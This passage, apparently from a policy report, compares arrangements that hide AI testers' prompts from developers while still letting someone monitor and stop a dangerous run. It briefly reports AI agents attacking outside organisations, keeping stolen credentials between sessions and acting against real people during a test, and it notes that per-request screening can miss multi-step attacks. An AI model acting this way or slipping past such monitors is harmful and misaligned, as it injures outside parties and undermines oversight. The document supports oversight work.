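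| Zero data retention | The text during processing, and metadata afterwards | An auditor with access to the developer's systems | The developer has no text to investigate later |
| Zero retention, with a log held by the tester or a third party | The same, plus any entries the holder releases | The holder controls its own log but cannot rule out other copies | Storing and protecting the log |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Anthropic's or a cloud company's software reads the text, but staff cannot | The customer, for its own storage only | Storage and usage fees |
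| Model on the tester's machines | Only what the tester reports | The tester | Hardware, and protecting the weights if they are secret |
| Secure enclave | Times, approximate lengths and any agreed outputs | Both sides, using a report signed by the chip | Engineering work and extra computing |

A tester wants to hide its method from the developer, but somebody has to be able to stop a dangerous run. These needs conflict less than they seem to, because every reply comes back to the tester, who can monitor the run whatever the developer has promised about logging. The developer can act as a second monitor and can cut off access to the model. It can cut off access without reading anything if the tester telephones and asks.

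The less the developer can see of a test, though, the more the test relies on the tester's own monitoring. UK AISI took three days to notice that models in its July 2026 test were acting against real people and organisations, so a second monitor could have helped.

### Contracts and zero data retention

A contract costs little and can cover acts that no technical setting prevents, such as briefing ministers on what the logs contain. It can set penalties, require the developer to tell the tester when someone opens a log, and give an outside auditor the right to inspect the logs. Without an audit, the tester has to trust the developer to comply. A contract alone leaves the text readable, so the developer can run any monitor on it, but the tester's method stays hidden only as long as everyone at the company keeps to the agreement.

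Under zero data retention, the developer does not keep the text, but its programs can still read a prompt as it passes through. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that Anthropic's standard zero-retention safeguards screen each request for signs of misuse. This can catch a single dangerous request but may miss an attack made up of many steps that each look harmless. Pogorelec cites an operation against about 50 organisations in which an AI agent gave parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen passwords and keys between sessions.

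Losing the text matters most after an incident like Anthropic's January 2026 break-in, which was discovered only through old transcripts. If a developer keeps nothing, the tester's copy may be the only record of what the model did.

Metadata may still be enough to spot a stolen account. In March 2026, attackers stole a key METR used to access public models and ran up a large bill, as METR (2026) disclosed in August. Even daily usage totals could reveal a theft like that.

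Testers can also plant invented facts in their prompts to catch a developer that breaks its promise. Suppose a tester sends a developer 20 prompts, each of which mentions an invented chemical and assigns it one of ten colours at random. When the developer releases its next model, the tester asks it to pick each chemical's colour from the ten. A model that had never trained on the prompts would guess about two correctly, and would get seven or more right only about once in 400 tests. If it got 15 right, somebody had almost certainly trained it on the prompts.

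The trap could also identify the source. If the tester gave each developer a different set of colours and put those prompts nowhere else, a match would point to one developer's copy. That would help because comparing old and new questions cannot distinguish a developer's logs from a leak elsewhere.

A low score on the trap would prove little, however. A model can train on a sentence without memorising it, and engineers could remove odd-looking prompts before training. The trap would also fail to detect an employee who read the questions and used them to brief the company's lobbyists, because that would leave no trace in the model.

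### Logs held by the tester or a third party

When the developer holds the only full log, an overseer who needs it later must trust the developer to hand over all of it. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, faced this problem when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Reuters reported that they had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. The gaps may have been innocent, but an investigator who missed them would have worked from an incomplete record.

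If the tester keeps the log of its own tests, it has no such problem, and UK AISI could reconstruct its July incident this way. But the developer may then worry that a tester who caused harm would alter the log before handing it over. The two sides can guard against this with a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. At the end of each day, the tester sends the developer the hash of that day's log. The developer cannot work out the questions from the hash. If the tester later has to produce the log, the developer computes the hash again and checks that it matches, since changing even one letter would produce a different hash.

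The hash cannot prove that the tester recorded everything. But the developer knows from its billing records how many requests the account made, so it could tell if entries were missing.

Testers have to protect these logs as carefully as a developer would. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed, which limit who knows what. In May 2026 attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. The attempt failed, and METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information. It called both this attempt and the stolen key near-misses, and spent more on security afterwards.

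A third party could hold the log instead and release entries only when the contract allowed it. This would help if neither side trusted the other to keep an honest record. It would also put the questions on another organisation's computers, where hackers could look for them.

Storing a log outside the developer does not by itself stop a dangerous run, because stopping one requires a program that reads the text as it arrives. The tester can run that program, and so could a third party if it received the log live. Storing the log elsewhere also doesn't prove that the developer kept no copy, so the tester still needs a zero-retention promise and the same means of checking it.

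### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public beta in November 2026, combines customer-held transcripts with monitoring across many requests. The business customer stores the prompts and replies in its own cloud account and encrypts them with its own keys. Anthropic says that neither it nor the cloud company keeps a copy once the text has reached that account.

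Automated systems then scan the stored conversations for suspicious patterns. When they find one, they create an alert called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or replies. The customer's security staff can retrieve the alert and investigate. Pogorelec writes that nobody at Anthropic or the cloud company can review the conversations, and that the conversations are not used to train models or classifiers. For customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or a service managed by Google, the cloud company runs the monitoring and the data stays within its systems.

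Pogorelec quotes a Cisco engineer in support of the system but names no AI tester who uses it. She also does not say what metadata Anthropic receives. That could matter to a tester, because a list of alerts with their times might show which part of a test produced alarming behaviour, even without the transcript.

The system might help a tester stop a dangerous run. Its monitoring is meant to catch AI agents that go beyond what their users intended, including by breaking into outside systems, which is close to what happened in UK AISI's test. But a hacking test would probably trigger alerts constantly unless the tester told the software which targets were allowed. Somebody on the tester's side would also have to act on the alerts promptly, even on weekends, because a Safety Case left unread in storage wouldn't stop a run.

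The tester's method would be better hidden than with an ordinary log, but software supplied by Anthropic or a cloud company would still read every question. The EU code would seem to require a signatory to get the tester's permission for that, because the software analyses inputs. The tester would also have to trust the company's account of what the software sends out.

Customers can keep an audit log of access to their stored data, which would be unusually useful to an overseer because a tester might be able to see when the monitoring software opened a transcript. The Senate staff investigating the CIA had no such log. But the log covers only the customer's storage, and the text has already passed through the servers that run the model. A tester would still have to trust Anthropic's word that no copy remained on those servers.

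### Running the model on the tester's machines

A tester that has the model's weights can run the model on machines disconnected from the developer. The developer then can't see what the tester asks or when, and the tester can confirm this by watching its own network. This hides the tester's method better than any other arrangement. The tester can also stop a run by switching off its own machine, but the developer can no longer act as a second monitor or cut off the model from outside.

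This is straightforward with an open-weight model if the tester has enough hardware. A tester that rents another company's machines has to trust that company not to log its work, and may also have technical trouble, as Epoch AI did with DeepSeek-V3.2.

An unreleased closed model is much harder to obtain in this way. Signatories of the EU code must keep a register of every device that stores such a model's weights and prevent anyone from copying them to a device they don't manage. A developer could presumably register and approve a government machine, but the government would have to protect the weights to the developer's satisfaction. The classified environments mentioned in CAISI's agreements might allow this. UK AISI depends on developers' goodwill, so asking for the weights each time could use up a lot of its bargaining power.

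A developer also has a safety reason to refuse. If a tester's copy with reduced safeguards is stolen, nobody can withdraw it, whereas a stolen API key stops working as soon as the developer cancels it.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is meant to give a tester similar privacy while the model stays with the developer. The enclave is a protected area of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts, so even the machine's administrator should be unable to read it. The developer puts the model's weights inside, and the tester sends its questions there. Neither should be able to see what the other put in.

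Before sending anything, the tester needs to know which program is running in the enclave, because a program there could copy its prompts to the developer's disk. The chip produces a signed report, called an attestation, which contains a hash of the program. The tester compares this with the hash of a program that both sides have inspected, and checks the signature using the chip maker's public key. If both checks succeed, the tester encrypts its prompts so that only the enclave can decrypt them.

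This provides evidence about how the system handles the tester's questions, which a contract or a retention setting does not. But the evidence covers only the program in the enclave. The tester still has to trust the chip maker, and the developer physically has the machine, which makes tampering easier. Somebody also has to examine the program closely enough to notice any hidden way for it to send data out. Outside the enclave, the developer can see when messages arrive and roughly how long they are, unless the program adds padding and delays.

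OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, piloted this approach in the 2024 trial that hid UK AISI's questions from Anthropic. The trial showed that the parts could work together, but because the model and the questions were public, it did not show how well they would protect secrets that somebody wanted to steal. The later double-blind pilot with a Google model, described by Trask and colleagues, came closer to a real test because its prompts were new.

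Charnock and colleagues note that the enclaves also still require all parties to be online at the same time, which is awkward for a tester in London with a few days to examine a model in California. They expect that companies won't be able to rely on such privacy tools at scale until the tools handle large computations more efficiently and take less work to operate. The EU code may encourage adoption, because it tells signatories to use similar hardware, where appropriate, to protect unreleased weights while a model is running. A developer that had already installed this hardware would have less to build for testers.

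An enclave keeps the developer from watching a dangerous run, though the tester can still watch the model's replies. To add a second monitor, the two sides could put a safety classifier inside the enclave and allow it to send out only an instruction to stop. The tester would have to inspect the classifier first, because a more detailed alert could reveal the test. The developer would have to accept that its model might stop mid-test, and that it wouldn't learn why until the tester explained.
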